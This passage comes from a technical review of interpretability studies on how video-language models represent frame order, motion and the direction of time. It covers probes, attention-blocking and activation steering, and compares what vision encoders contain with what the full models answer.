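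- Blocking attention from later frames to earlier ones did the most damage near layer 10, where the probability fell by 4 to 6 points.
- Blocking attention from the question to the frames did the most damage near layer 15, with a drop of more than 10 points in one format.
- Blocking the final token's attention to the frames had almost no effect, but blocking its attention to the question cost more than 40 points in two formats.

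The last frame seems to collect much of the information. When the question could attend only to the last frame, the probability usually fell by less than 2 points. With only the first frame, it fell by more than 8 points on multiple-choice questions. But the last frame doesn't collect everything, since limiting the question to it throughout layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points on the tests. Deleting all the video's tokens from layer 20 on lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

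These experiments used short clips. Shi and colleagues sampled eight frames, which Qwen2.5-VL merged into four, so "the last frame" held a quarter of the visual input. Their test, TempCompass, also includes many questions that don't depend on order. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) found that shuffling the frames lowered accuracy by 30 to 37 points on questions about the order of events or changes in an object, but by only about 1 point on questions about actions. An average over all the questions therefore understates how much order matters for those that depend on it.

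The causal mask doesn't guarantee that a model uses frame order, either. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) shuffled the frames of videos showing people's emotions and concluded that the causal mask was failing to convey frame order in these videos.

### When position numbers decide

Rahman repeated Shi and colleagues' frame-reversal experiment on newer models but scored the answers differently. If a cube moves left in the original video, it moves right when the frames are reversed. A drop in "left" answers could mean that the model followed the reversed frames or that the conflicting signals disrupted its answers. Rahman therefore also counted the "right" answers. The table shows the results for questions about the direction of motion, where guessing gives 25%.

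| Model | Ordinary reversed video: reversed direction (%) | Reversed frames, original positions: reversed direction (%) | Reversed frames, original positions: original direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63 | 61 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79 | 65 | 5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 65 | 5 | 62 |
| Molmo2-8B | 60 | 8 | 67 |

Qwen3-VL's answers followed the order of the frames, as Shi and colleagues would predict, while Molmo2's followed the position numbers. When both frames and position numbers were reversed, Molmo2's answer was usually the reversed direction of motion. Restoring only the original position numbers changed its answer to a direction that the frames didn't show.

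Molmo2 lets vision tokens attend to each other in both directions, so it must get the order of its frames from something other than the causal mask. The account by Shi and colleagues could still hold for models with a causal mask, but PerceptionLM fits it less well. PerceptionLM has a causal mask and a single axis of position numbers, and its answers fell between those of the other two models, leaning towards the order given by the position numbers. A causal mask lets a model use the order of the frames, but whether it does so also depends on its position encoding, and probably on its training.

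Rahman also trained linear probes to read frame order inside the language model. In Qwen3-VL-4B, accuracy rose from 27% at the input of layer 3 to 84% by layer 20. This rise didn't occur when Rahman reversed the position numbers. Yet with the numbers reversed and the frames in their natural order, the model's accuracy on questions about changes in an object fell only from 94.4% to 86.8%. The model can therefore use information about order that the probe doesn't read. This information may come from comparisons between frames, such as "open now, closed before", which don't require a number for each frame.

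These position numbers seem to have little effect on how a model represents a video's speed. When Rahman stretched or compressed their spacing in Qwen3-VL, the model did not treat the video as playing at a different speed.

### From frames to the words of the question

Kim and colleagues traced the same route in LLaVA-NeXT, an image model that they had trained further on video. They blocked attention between frames in the first half of the layers and tested only questions that the 7B model had previously answered correctly. Accuracy fell by 18% to 61%, but these drops aren't directly comparable because the tasks had different numbers of answer options. Random guessing would have lowered accuracy by about 50 points with two options and 75 with four. The last column shows the actual drop as a share of the drop expected from guessing.

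| Task | Options | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share of the drop to guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of two scenes | 2 | 18.0 | 36 |
| Which action came first | 2 | 20.2 | 40 |
| An action or its opposite | 2 | 24.1 | 48 |
| Direction of motion | 4 | 44.8 | 60 |
| Number of moving objects | 4 | 60.8 | 81 |

Questions about motion are still affected most, but the gap between tasks is smaller than it appears in the raw figures. Some answers changed to their opposites, such as from a person standing up to a person sitting down, or from a sphere moving right to a sphere moving left.

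Blocking attention between frames hardly affected the original image-only model on most tasks. The exchange of information between frames seems to develop during training on video. A causal mask is not enough to produce it, since the image-only model has one too.

Kim and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the video's tokens in the 13B version of the model. Words for objects and places appeared in very early layers, and words for actions and time appeared from the middle layers on. The action and time words appeared mostly at tokens that didn't already resemble a spatial word, such as "sit" around a seated person. This order makes sense, because the model has to represent what is in each frame before it can represent how the frames differ. Earlier layers may still contain temporal information in another form.

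The information moved from the frames to the words of the question. In multiple-choice questions, it gathered at the correct option, such as "take off jacket", and then passed to the final token. For questions about direction or number, it went to other words in the question before reaching the option. When there were no options, the information gathered at the final token, though in longer answers some of it gathered instead at verbs the model had already written.

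To test whether these routes are enough, Kim and colleagues kept only the attention connections along them, 42% of the total in the 7B model. Accuracy on TVBench, a test built to make single frames less useful, fell from 51.5% to 51.2%. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen connections lowered it to 40.1%.

In the wrong answers examined, information flowed from the video to the question much as it did in correct ones. The error usually arose earlier, in how the model related the frames to one another. Blocking attention between frames made some wrong answers less likely, which suggests the model had compared the frames incorrectly. It made others more likely, perhaps because the model was already relying on the static scene.

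### Temporal IDs

Kang and colleagues found a counterpart to their spatial IDs in video models. They made eight-frame videos with rendered objects and recorded the activation of the word for each object. They then averaged these activations as they had for positions in an image, which gave a vector for each point in time. These temporal IDs lay roughly along a line, and the activation of "before" was closer to its early end than the activation of "after" was.

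One experiment changed the order of events represented inside LLaVA-Video without changing the video. Adding a later time ID to an object's word shifted the answer towards "after", and adding an earlier one shifted it towards "before". Another experiment swapped activations between a video and its reverse. Swapping those of the object words had its effect in the middle layers, although the results were noisier than for images.

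The team also found temporal IDs in Qwen2.5 and VideoLLaMA3. Qwen2.5 has explicit time IDs in its position encoding, while the other two models receive only text stating the video's length and number of frames. The IDs can therefore arise without a separate time axis. The team's derivation for images doesn't cover this case, because it treats spatial IDs as copies of the encoder's position signal. If an encoder processes each frame separately, it has no time signal to copy, so the language model has to produce one.

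A temporal ID records when something appears but not how it moves. A label for "late in the video" would help answer "Did the cup appear before the plate?" but not "Is the car speeding up?" Kang and colleagues note that they tested only questions of the first kind.

### How much like a bag of frames?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *CIRCUITPROBE*. They tested models from the LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL families on questions about people handling objects, and concluded that the models often work more like a bag of frames, adding up evidence from each frame without representing the change itself.

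Some of the evidence comes from applying the logit lens at one token position throughout a clip of someone standing up. Words related to sitting persisted after the movement had begun, then gradually gave way to words related to standing. The decoded words reflected each moment with some delay, and no word for the transition stood out.

They also rearranged the frames of clips on which the models had answered correctly. The table shows the percentage of answers that were still correct.

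| Model | Neighbouring frames swapped | All frames shuffled | Frames reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, video version | 97.0 | 79.3 | 54.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image version | 97.4 | 82.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 89.6 | 89.1 | 79.4 |

A model that treated a video purely as a bag of frames would give the same answer for any frame order, so these results rule out the simplest version of the idea. They are consistent with a model that gives the most weight to recent frames, because reversal always puts the first frame last and a random shuffle seldom does. We would expect the same pattern from Shi and colleagues' finding that the last frame collects information, so the two accounts agree more than their wording suggests.

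Another experiment shows how much the video version of LLaVA-NeXT depends on object tokens. When researchers replaced the relevant object's tokens with an average token, the model answered only 17.3% of open-ended questions correctly. When they instead inserted the embedding of the object's name, such as "towel", it answered 82.9% correctly. But many of these questions asked which object a person had used, so the inserted word could have supplied the answer.

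Finally, Zhang and colleagues amplified the output of attention heads that spread their attention over many frames. In Qwen2.5-VL, amplifying these heads in layers 20 to 25 raised the TempCompass score from 73.6% to 76.0% with 16 frames, but only from 74.6% to 75.4% with 32. The largest gains in the two LLaVA-OneVision models were 1.0 and 0.2 points. These are the best results from six ranges of layers, so they are weak evidence that these heads are responsible for temporal reasoning.

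The studies agree more about where information moves in the model than about what that information is. Information passes between frames in the early and middle layers. The result passes to words in the question in the middle layers, and then to the final token. For the 7B LLaVA-NeXT model, Kim and colleagues place these three steps at roughly layers 6 to 15, 6 to 20 and 16 to 25, which is consistent with the peaks near layers 10 and 15 that Shi and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-VL. Kang and colleagues' object words belong to the second step.

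The two studies disagree about when objects become readable. Zhang and colleagues found that the logit lens named objects reliably only in middle to late layers, whereas Kim and colleagues saw spatial words almost from the first layer. But Kim and colleagues plotted normalised keyword counts, which show when a kind of word appears but not how many tokens resemble it. Zhang and colleagues measured how many of an object's tokens had its name as their top word, a stricter standard.

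### Newer models, motion and longer videos

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, looked for the last part of this route in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5. They ran each model on a video and its reverse and compared the final token's activations at every layer *l*:

$$\hat{\tau}_l = \frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{forward}} - h_l^{\text{reversed}} \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{forward}} \rVert}$$

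In all three models, the difference was small in the early layers, peaked in the middle to late layers and then shrank. The peak was much lower when the question was whether the video had been filmed indoors or outdoors. The final token therefore seems to collect information about order mainly when the question requires it. Blocking the final token's attention did the most damage around the same layers. This also cut the token off from the question, so the result shows in which layers it collects information but not from which tokens.

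Luan and colleagues studied motion itself in Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B. On 164 clips, they trained linear probes to tell whether an object was speeding up or slowing down. In the middle layers, the video's tokens revealed this with 84% accuracy in Qwen3.5 and 80% in Qwen3-VL, but with at most 61% in Molmo2. (With so few clips, each figure is uncertain by about 7 points.)

The probe received the time steps side by side, so some of the comparison could have happened in the probe. But it couldn't have computed the answer from the object's positions alone, because no single weighted sum of positions works for both directions of motion. When a car moving right speeds up, each step to the right is longer than the one before, and for a car moving left the signs are reversed. The two Qwen models must therefore encode something more useful than a list of positions in a form the probe can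 read.

Luan and colleagues then trained the language models on 4,000 synthetic clips while leaving the encoders and connectors unchanged. They chose the clips so that the frames without their order gave almost no clue to the answer. For example, a clip of a ball speeding up shows the ball slowing down when played backwards, but the frames are the same. After training, the probe's accuracy on Molmo2's video tokens rose from 61% to 86%, and the model chose correctly between the two answers 90% of the time. When the team shuffled the frames of the training clips, the models stayed close to chance.

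A language model can thus learn to represent motion from frames that the encoder processed one at a time. It is less clear whether the model uses the directions that the probe found, since removing up to 16 of them changed the models' choices by at most 1.2 points.

There is much less evidence about long videos. Kim and colleagues repeated their test of the main routes on LongVideoBench, and accuracy fell only from 46.1% to 45.5% when they kept 42% of the attention connections. But the total number of connections was the same as in their eight-frame experiments, so the longer recordings did not give the language model a longer input. Rahman's clips had up to 72 frames and those of Luan and colleagues up to 64, which covers only about half a minute at two frames per second. The last of four merged frames can attend to everything before it and pass on a summary, but the last of several hundred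 would have to condense a much longer sequence of events into the same number of tokens. Repeating the last-frame test of Shi and colleagues at that length would show whether it can.

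## Which temporal information is never encoded and which is overridden

Suppose a multimodal model is shown a video of a burning candle played backwards, so that the candle grows, and describes the candle melting. The model may never have represented the order of events, or it may have represented the order but answered with what candles usually do. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* calls the first an encoding failure and the second a prior override. Changing the language model's late layers can help only with a prior override.

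REVEAL consists of five tests in which the expected answer differs from what the video shows. The study attributes failures on camera motion and on scenes split across frames to information that was never encoded. It attributes failures on disturbed sequences, false claims by the user and misleading questions to information being overridden. The researchers tested 12 models, though not every model on every test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

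| | Camera motion | Scene split into strips (before, after) | Rejecting false claims | Noticing temporal anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 | 95, 92 | 89.6 | 97.0 |
| Guessing | 16.7 | – | 50 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3 | 74, 8 | 78.9 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13.7 | 57, 19 | 48.1 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.3 | not tested | 41.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.3 | 54, 6 | 29.9 | 2.9 |
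| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 14.3 | 43, 3 | 25.5 | 3.7 |

### Two probe curves

To separate the two failures, the researchers trained linear probes at six stages of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One set classified clips as showing one of four camera motions, and the other classified them as playing forwards or backwards.

| Stage | Camera motion (guessing: 25%) | Direction of time (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| End of the vision encoder | 39.3 | 73.1 |
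| After the connector | 37.8 | 71.3 |
| Language model, layer 3 | 36.1 | 66.2 |
| Layer 9 | 37.4 | 67.9 |
| Layer 18 | 32.8 | 51.4 |
| Layer 26 | 34.2 | 53.0 |

The curve should stay low throughout if the encoder doesn't capture a property of the video, and start high and then fall if the language model discards or outweighs the property. Camera motion fits the first pattern and the direction of time fits the second, but both curves have other possible explanations.

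### Camera motion

In the camera test, the scene stays still while the view pans left or right, tilts up or down, or zooms in or out. The eight models given this test scored between 13.7% and 24.3%. Longer clips, higher frame rates and stronger zooms didn't help, and scenes rendered in three dimensions raised scores by only about two points.

The study argues that scores below chance (16.7%) reveal a bias against the correct answer, but they are too close to chance to show that. The reported percentages imply about 300 clips, and random guessing on 300 clips would score between 12% and 21% about 19 times out of 20. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored clearly above that range.

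The probe's score of 39.3% is very unlikely to be luck, since chance is 25% and the test set has 320 clips. Some information about camera motion is therefore readable at the end of the encoder, although the study describes the score as barely above chance.

The probe may also have missed much of the information in the vectors. Before training it, the researchers averaged each frame's vectors over the whole image, the same step that hid a truck's blinker from the probes of Theodoridis and colleagues. In the simulated pans, the picture slides sideways and whatever leaves on one side returns on the other, so the content and the average hardly change from frame to frame. Even if the patch vectors recorded the shift perfectly, this probe could have detected little of it. Averaging removes less information about the direction of time, because a door that opens changes the content of the frame.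 Inside the language model, the researchers probed only the last vision token, so they would have missed information spread over the other tokens.

*Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs* (2026) used a more flexible probe on intermediate layers of the same encoder. Accuracy was highest at a shallow layer and fell in later ones, so the encoder seems to weaken information about camera motion. *CamChoreo* (2026) proposes a remedy that leaves the encoder unchanged. It adds a small module that extracts one "camera token" from each frame, lets these tokens attend to one another across the video, and inserts each one before its frame's vision tokens.

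For moving objects, by contrast, *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) found that a linear probe could identify which of four directions an object moved in, with 99.8% accuracy at the end of the encoder and 96.5% after the connector. The model still failed to name the direction reliably, so in this case the cause must lie in the language model.

### Scenes split across frames

Qwen2.5-VL's encoder merges frames in pairs, and each pair forms one temporal group. Four frames of 448 by 448 pixels give two groups of 1,024 patches each. In most layers, the encoder divides each group into windows of 8 by 8 patches, and a patch attends only to the 64 patches in its own window, or 3.1% of all 2,048. Four of the 32 layers are meant to let patches attend more widely.

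*REVEAL* measured attention between the two groups and found it was exactly zero in every layer, including those four. Softmax gives some weight to every pair of tokens unless a mask excludes it, so the encoder's design must block this attention. If a line starts in one group and ends in the other, no vector in the encoder can represent that the two parts meet.

The language model could still connect the groups of frames, since it normally passes information between frames in its early and middle layers. To test this, the researchers drew points joined by lines and spread the drawing over four frames. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the connections within each group but never the one that crossed between groups, even when the line was ten pixels wide, so the language model didn't make up for the gap in the encoder. But this evidence comes from a single crossing line, and the five repetitions add little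 because the model ran without randomness and gave the same answer each time.

The strip test replaces each frame of a real video with four copies, each showing only 24 of 128 vertical strips on a black background. The visible strips change from copy to copy, so all 128 appear within six frames. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on questions about time fell from 74% to 8%, while people's fell only from 95% to 92%.

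Gemini could also answer "cannot determine" in this version. Without that option, its accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, still about twice the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Gemini therefore did extract some information from the strips, and much of the drop to 8% probably came from it choosing "cannot determine" because the video looked strange. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score of 6% without the option is harder to interpret. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the strips must have disrupted its answers in some other way too.

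The models also received different numbers of frames. If the original video runs at 30 frames per second, the masked version runs at 120, and all the strips appear within a twentieth of a second, so a person sees a flickering but nearly complete picture. Gemini received 24 frames per second, which would still cover every strip within a quarter of a second. The open models received 64 frames in total, which for a 40-second clip is one masked frame in 75. Because the masks repeat every six frames, a model that took exactly every 75th frame would receive only the same two masks, which show at most 48 of the 128 strips.

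A separate control avoids this problem. The researchers cut still images into four quadrants and showed the quadrants either as a four-frame video, one per frame, or together in one picture. The questions required information from more than one quadrant, such as reading a word that ran across the centre. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% on the video and 76% on the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4% and 48%, and people scored 84% and 96%.

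This is better evidence than the strip test of a problem with combining frames. The study also uses it to argue that unfamiliar input can't explain the failure, because unfamiliarity should have lowered both scores. But unfamiliarity might have lowered only one, since four quadrants put together make an ordinary picture, while a frame that is three quarters empty is unusual. A fairer comparison would show the quadrants in one picture, either with wide gaps between them or in the wrong places.

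### Is the direction of time lost or moved?

The fall from 73.1% in the encoder to 53.0% at layer 26 is the main evidence for override. The two figures come from different probes, however. The encoder probe received the averages of all the time steps side by side and computed

$$y = \sum_t w_t \cdot h_t + b$$

where *h*ₜ is the average vector for time step *t*, and *w*ₜ is a separate set of weights for that step. If a direction in the vectors marks how broken a vase looks, the probe can give it a positive weight at the end of the clip and a negative weight at the beginning. It then detects a breaking vase although no single vector represents breaking. Since the encoder blocks attention between temporal groups, the probe must have made most of these comparisons itself. Han and colleagues used a probe that ignores order and found the same encoder at chance.

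The studies also differ in that *REVEAL* trained and tested its probes on clips from the same collections, while Han and colleagues tested theirs on a separate collection. A probe can score higher when its training and test clips come from the same collection, because it can learn patterns specific to that collection, such as people tending to reach for an object early in a clip.

The figures from inside the language model are more informative because the researchers used the same probe at all four layers, and it read only one vector, the last vision token. At layers 3 and 9, the probe identified the direction of time with 66% to 68% accuracy, so the language model had evidently combined information from different frames by then. At layer 18, accuracy was close to chance.

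The study concludes that expectations override the signal between these layers, though it acknowledges that a linear probe can't rule out that the information survives in a nonlinear form. A simpler possibility is that the information moved to the words of the question, as information about order normally does in the middle layers. The model writes its answer from the final text token, not from the last vision token. Shi and colleagues, who also studied Qwen2.5-VL, could delete all of a video's tokens from layer 20 on with almost no loss of accuracy. If the model no longer needs a token, a fall in how well a probe can read information there is weak evidence that the model has lost that information.

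A better test of override would use a question about the direction of time and probe the final token, where Shin and colleagues found a clear response to reversal. The language model also has one more layer after layer 26.

### Expectations about events

In the override account, models describe what usually happens instead of what the video shows. In one example from *REVEAL*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano reported nothing unusual in a reversed clip of water being poured. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as an inserted car or a colour shift, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames or a missing section. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-VL series detected far more spatial anomalies (19.3% at 7 billion parameters, 56.2% at 72 billion), but their scores for temporal anomalies stayed below 3%.

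A model can miss an anomaly and still detect the order of events. In Rahman's tests, Qwen3-VL-8B usually identified the reversed direction of motion when a clip ran backwards. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B detected only 3.1% of REVEAL's temporal anomalies. The two tests used different models and clips, but their questions also differed. A model may correctly report that a cube moves right without flagging the motion as strange.

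Removing a section of a video tests expectations more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct sequence of visible actions from four options in 70% of cases, but when it described the clip in its own words, only 38% of its descriptions were limited to what was visible. People scored 82% and 78% on the same two tasks.

The wording of a question can also outweigh the video. Researchers rearranged the steps of cooking videos, replaced the videos with black frames or paired the questions with unrelated clips. Between 56% and 70% of the models' errors were the answer an ordinary recipe would suggest, compared with 2.6% of people's errors. When the frames were black, only 9.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses were that it couldn't answer.

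The researchers replaced the real video with random noise in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 1.98 with a neutral question and 0.10 with one that suggested an answer. Because the experiment changed the input itself, the result is direct evidence that the video had little influence on the next token under a leading question. It doesn't show whether the model had encoded the video's contents.

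In the test of false claims, a user who claims to be an expert describes something that didn't happen, such as two events in the wrong order, and asks whether it is true. Ten of the 11 models agreed more often than not. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of false claims before instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests) and 29.1% after it. The test contains no true claims, so the models may just tend to say "yes". The study also found that false claims reduced attention to the video, mostly in late layers of the instruction-tuned models, but this evidence is only correlational.

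### Forwards or backwards?

Arrow-of-time tests measure whether a model can tell if a clip is playing forwards or backwards. Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025), in *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, found that nearly all the open models they tested gave the same answer whatever the video showed. On one set of clips, these models scored 50.0%, while GPT-4o scored 52.8%. The same insensitivity appears when a model has to find when an event happens in a video. *ArrowGEV* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B still located events such as "opening a door" in reversed videos, where the door closes.

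*Which Way Does Time Flow?* (Matta, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test that Han and colleagues later used for their probes. It uses 212 short clips whose direction is clear to people, such as falling objects and explosions, played both forward and backward. GPT-4.1 scored 60.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.9%, GPT-5 56.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 49.3%, compared with 89.2% for people. Giving GPT-4.1 all 30 frames per second instead of four raised its score by half a point, and more reasoning generally didn't help GPT-5 or Gemini.

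Most models preferred to answer "forward", as an override account would predict. GPT-5's scores imply that it called about 96% of forward clips forward, but also about 84% of reversed ones. This gap shows that GPT-5 had some information about direction. If the preference for "forward" were its only problem, removing it should bring GPT-5 close to human accuracy. However, a standard signal detection calculation, which separates bias from the ability to tell two cases apart, puts its accuracy without the bias at only about 66%. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had weak evidence about direction as well as a strong expectation that clips run forward.

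Training offers another way to find out what information a model could use. Xue and colleagues developed ArrowRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for matching a reference answer and for answering differently when the video is reversed:

$$r = \text{sim}(o, o^*) + \alpha\left[1 - \text{sim}(o, \tilde{o})\right]$$

Here *o* is the model's answer, *o*\* is the reference and *õ* is its answer when the video is reversed. The similarity measure sim runs from 0 to 1, and *α* weights the second reward. The method sets *α* to zero when reversing the video should barely change the answer.

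ArrowRL raised Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy on the two sets of forward and backward clips from 50.0% to 69.1% and from 51.6% to 72.6%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained only 1.4 and 3.2 points. Some training clips came from the same collection as the second test set, but accuracy on the first set improved almost as much. Qwen2-VL can therefore learn to use the order of frames to some extent. When Matta et al. and Han et al. trained the same model on labelled clips, it stayed near chance on their test. The training methods and test clips both differ, so it isn't clear which explains the gap.

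A model that Han and colleagues built shows most clearly that information can be available but unused. They connected the first version of InternVideo2, a video encoder that represents the direction of time well, to the language model Qwen2.5-7B. After general training on images and videos, the combined model scored 50.7%. Adding labelled forward and backward clips to the training data raised the score to 98.1%, above the human level. The encoder stayed fixed in both cases. The first model's failure fits neither of REVEAL's categories well. The encoder had captured the direction of time, and there is no sign that an expectation overrode it. The language model had apparently not learned to use it.

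A probe can miss temporal information that an encoder's output still contains in another form. In the later version of InternVideo2, which was trained further to align it with captions, a probe could detect the direction of time in the middle layers, but its accuracy fell to chance by the last layer. Yet a language model trained on this encoder's output reached 82.6%.

### Recovering suppressed evidence

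If a model represents the order of events but gives it too little weight, strengthening that signal should improve its answers without further training. *SPOD* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a method on three 7-billion-parameter models and on Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

SPOD first looks for distinctive frames in the middle layers, where a frame counts as distinctive if it resembles some of the other frames closely and others hardly at all. At a later layer (layer 22 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), it subtracts each frame's average activation from the next frame's and gives the changes at distinctive frames more weight. It then finds the four directions that account for most of this change. Four further directions, at right angles to these, come from the activations of the text and serve as an estimate of the model's expectations. Finally, SPOD splits the activation *h* from which the model writes its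 answer into three parts and rescales them:

$$\hat{h} = 1.2\,h_{\text{change}} + 0.5\,h_{\text{prior}} + h_{\text{rest}}$$

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score rose from 64.2 to 73.5 on VidHalluc, a test of false statements about actions, scene changes and the order of events. The other two small models gained 8.1 and 12.8 points. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score for ordering events was already high and rose only from 84.0 to 85.7.

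These gains support part of the override account. SPOD changes no weights and adds no outside information, so the useful evidence must already have been in the activations. Rescaling can't amplify a missing signal, so the gains, if anything, conflict with REVEAL's stronger claim that the signal is gone by the late layers.

It is less clear that the recovered evidence concerns the direction of time. Let Δ be the matrix whose rows are the differences between neighbouring frames. Playing the video backwards reverses the order of these rows and changes their signs. This leaves Δ^⊤Δ unchanged, and Δ^⊤Δ determines the directions that SPOD selects. SPOD would therefore choose the same directions for a door opening and a door closing, though only approximately in practice, because the causal mask makes each frame's activations depend on earlier frames. SPOD amplifies whatever the final activation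 contains along these directions, so it can help with order only if that activation already distinguishes the two cases. Lin and colleagues tested scene changes and the order of events, but not reversed playback.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, strengthening the change directions alone raised the ordering score by 2.5 points and weakening the text directions alone raised it by 0.6, but doing both raised it by 9.1. The text directions come from the same prompt that contains the question, so weakening them may also change how readily the model agrees with a description. In another test, Video-LLaVA's score on misleading questions rose from 41% to 91%, which a general shift towards rejecting descriptions could explain.

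Rescaling random directions by the same amounts would help tell these explanations apart, as would applying SPOD to REVEAL's camera clips. If camera motion never reaches the language model, SPOD should leave scores on those clips unchanged while improving answers about reversed videos.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen2.5-VL and other models from 2025 or earlier. Qwen3-VL-235B, from the next generation, still did poorly on REVEAL, although smaller models in the same family followed the order of frames well in Rahman's tests. The newest closed models in these experiments are GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results don't show how well closed models from 2026 judge the direction of time.

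## When the image information is present but the answer is wrong

A still image has no frames to lose before it reaches the vision encoder, so researchers can compare what the encoder's vectors contain with what the model answers about the same picture. Several comparisons published since 2025 found a large gap between the two, and most attribute it to the language model. The gap is real, but in some of these experiments the encoder had a much easier task than the full model.

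### Reading the encoder directly

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested four multimodal models that differ only in their vision encoder: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP or a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels. A two-layer MLP passes each encoder's vectors to the language model Vicuna v1.5. Because the encoders kept their original weights, the researchers could test the same visual questions on the encoder's vectors alone (a direct readout) and on the full model. The blind baseline is the full model's score with a blank image.

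In each of the three matching tasks, one photograph has a reference dot and another has four lettered dots. The readout picks the lettered dot whose patch vector is most similar to the vector at the reference dot. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the encoders.

| Task | Guessing | DINOv2: readout | DINOv2: model | DINOv2: blind | CLIP: readout | CLIP: model | CLIP: blind |
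|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth order: which of two objects is closer | 50 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Low-level matching: the same point in two pictures of a scene | 25 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Semantic matching: the same part of two similar objects | 25 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Functional matching: parts with the same use | 25 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
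| Art style: which of two paintings matches a third | 50 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd one out: which image shows a different object | 32.5 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

The readout beat the full model in all 24 combinations of encoder and task, although SigLIP's readout scored 24.8% on functional matching, no better than guessing. The full models often did little better with the image than without it, and in low-level matching the DINOv2 model did worse with it. Most of the full models' scores are so close to guessing that their order is largely luck, so it means little that the DINOv2 model came first in none of the six tasks, even though DINOv2 had the best readout in five.

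Three further experiments led Fu and colleagues to attribute the wrong answers to the language model. First, they applied the readouts to the vision tokens after the connector and at each layer of the language model, for the matching tasks and art style. The scores mostly held up, although some of DINOv2's fell sharply in the last layer. Next, they added up to ten learned vectors to the prompt, in case the prompt was causing the errors. This helped only slightly. Finally, they trained the encoder, the connector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples of each task, with 16.7 million adjustable weights each time. Training the language model helped most on most tasks, and it also increased attention to the dots and their letters.

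### How fair is the comparison?

The depth readout relied on more than the encoder's vectors. The team trained a decoder on indoor photographs with known depth, gave it the coordinates of the two boxes and compared the average depth inside each. The full model had no such training and had to find the boxes itself. The study also didn't probe for depth across the layers, so it doesn't show that depth information survives the connector.

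The matching readouts needed no training, which makes the gap on those tasks more informative. But they also received the coordinates of the dots, while the full model had to find the reference dot and the other four, compare what lay under them and read the right letter. Both photographs also had to fit in one input image. The models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so two square photographs side by side would each shrink to a quarter of their area, along with the letters.

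Putting the pictures in one input image can't explain all the errors. Fu and colleagues also gave the odd-one-out task to three models that accept several images separately, and only Qwen-VL, at 43.0%, clearly beat guessing. Prompt order may also contribute, because the question can't affect vision tokens that come before it. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which placing text before the image changed the vision tokens and modestly improved performance on three perceptual tasks.

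The training experiment shows where a repair is easiest, but the fault may lie elsewhere. The language model is the only part that receives the question, so it is the natural place to learn a new task, whatever caused the failure. According to the paper, the original training had changed only the connector, so Vicuna, a language model from 2023, had never learned to work with vision tokens. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose parts had trained together, showed a similar drop, but they are from 2023 and 2024. The study establishes that good visual features don't automatically lead to good answers, though it is weaker evidence about newer models.

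### Copying a coloured grid

*Grid2Matrix* tests newer models on a task that requires almost no knowledge of the world. The model receives a grid of coloured cells and a number for each colour, and must write out the numbers row by row. The table shows the percentage of cells each model got right when there were three colours. Guessing would get about 33%.

| Grid | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
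|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.9 | 69.6 |
| 9 × 9 | 65.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.1 | 40.0 |
| 12 × 12 | 41.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 35.7 | 34.6 |
| 20 × 20 | 33.7 | 64.4 | 84.3 | – | – |
| 32 × 32 | 0.0 | 34.1 | 35.0 | – | – |

The two open models scored close to chance on a 12 by 12 grid, although probes on their encoders could read every cell of a 32 by 32 grid. The study calls this gap "digital agnosia", after a neurological condition in which people can see an object but can't recognise it.

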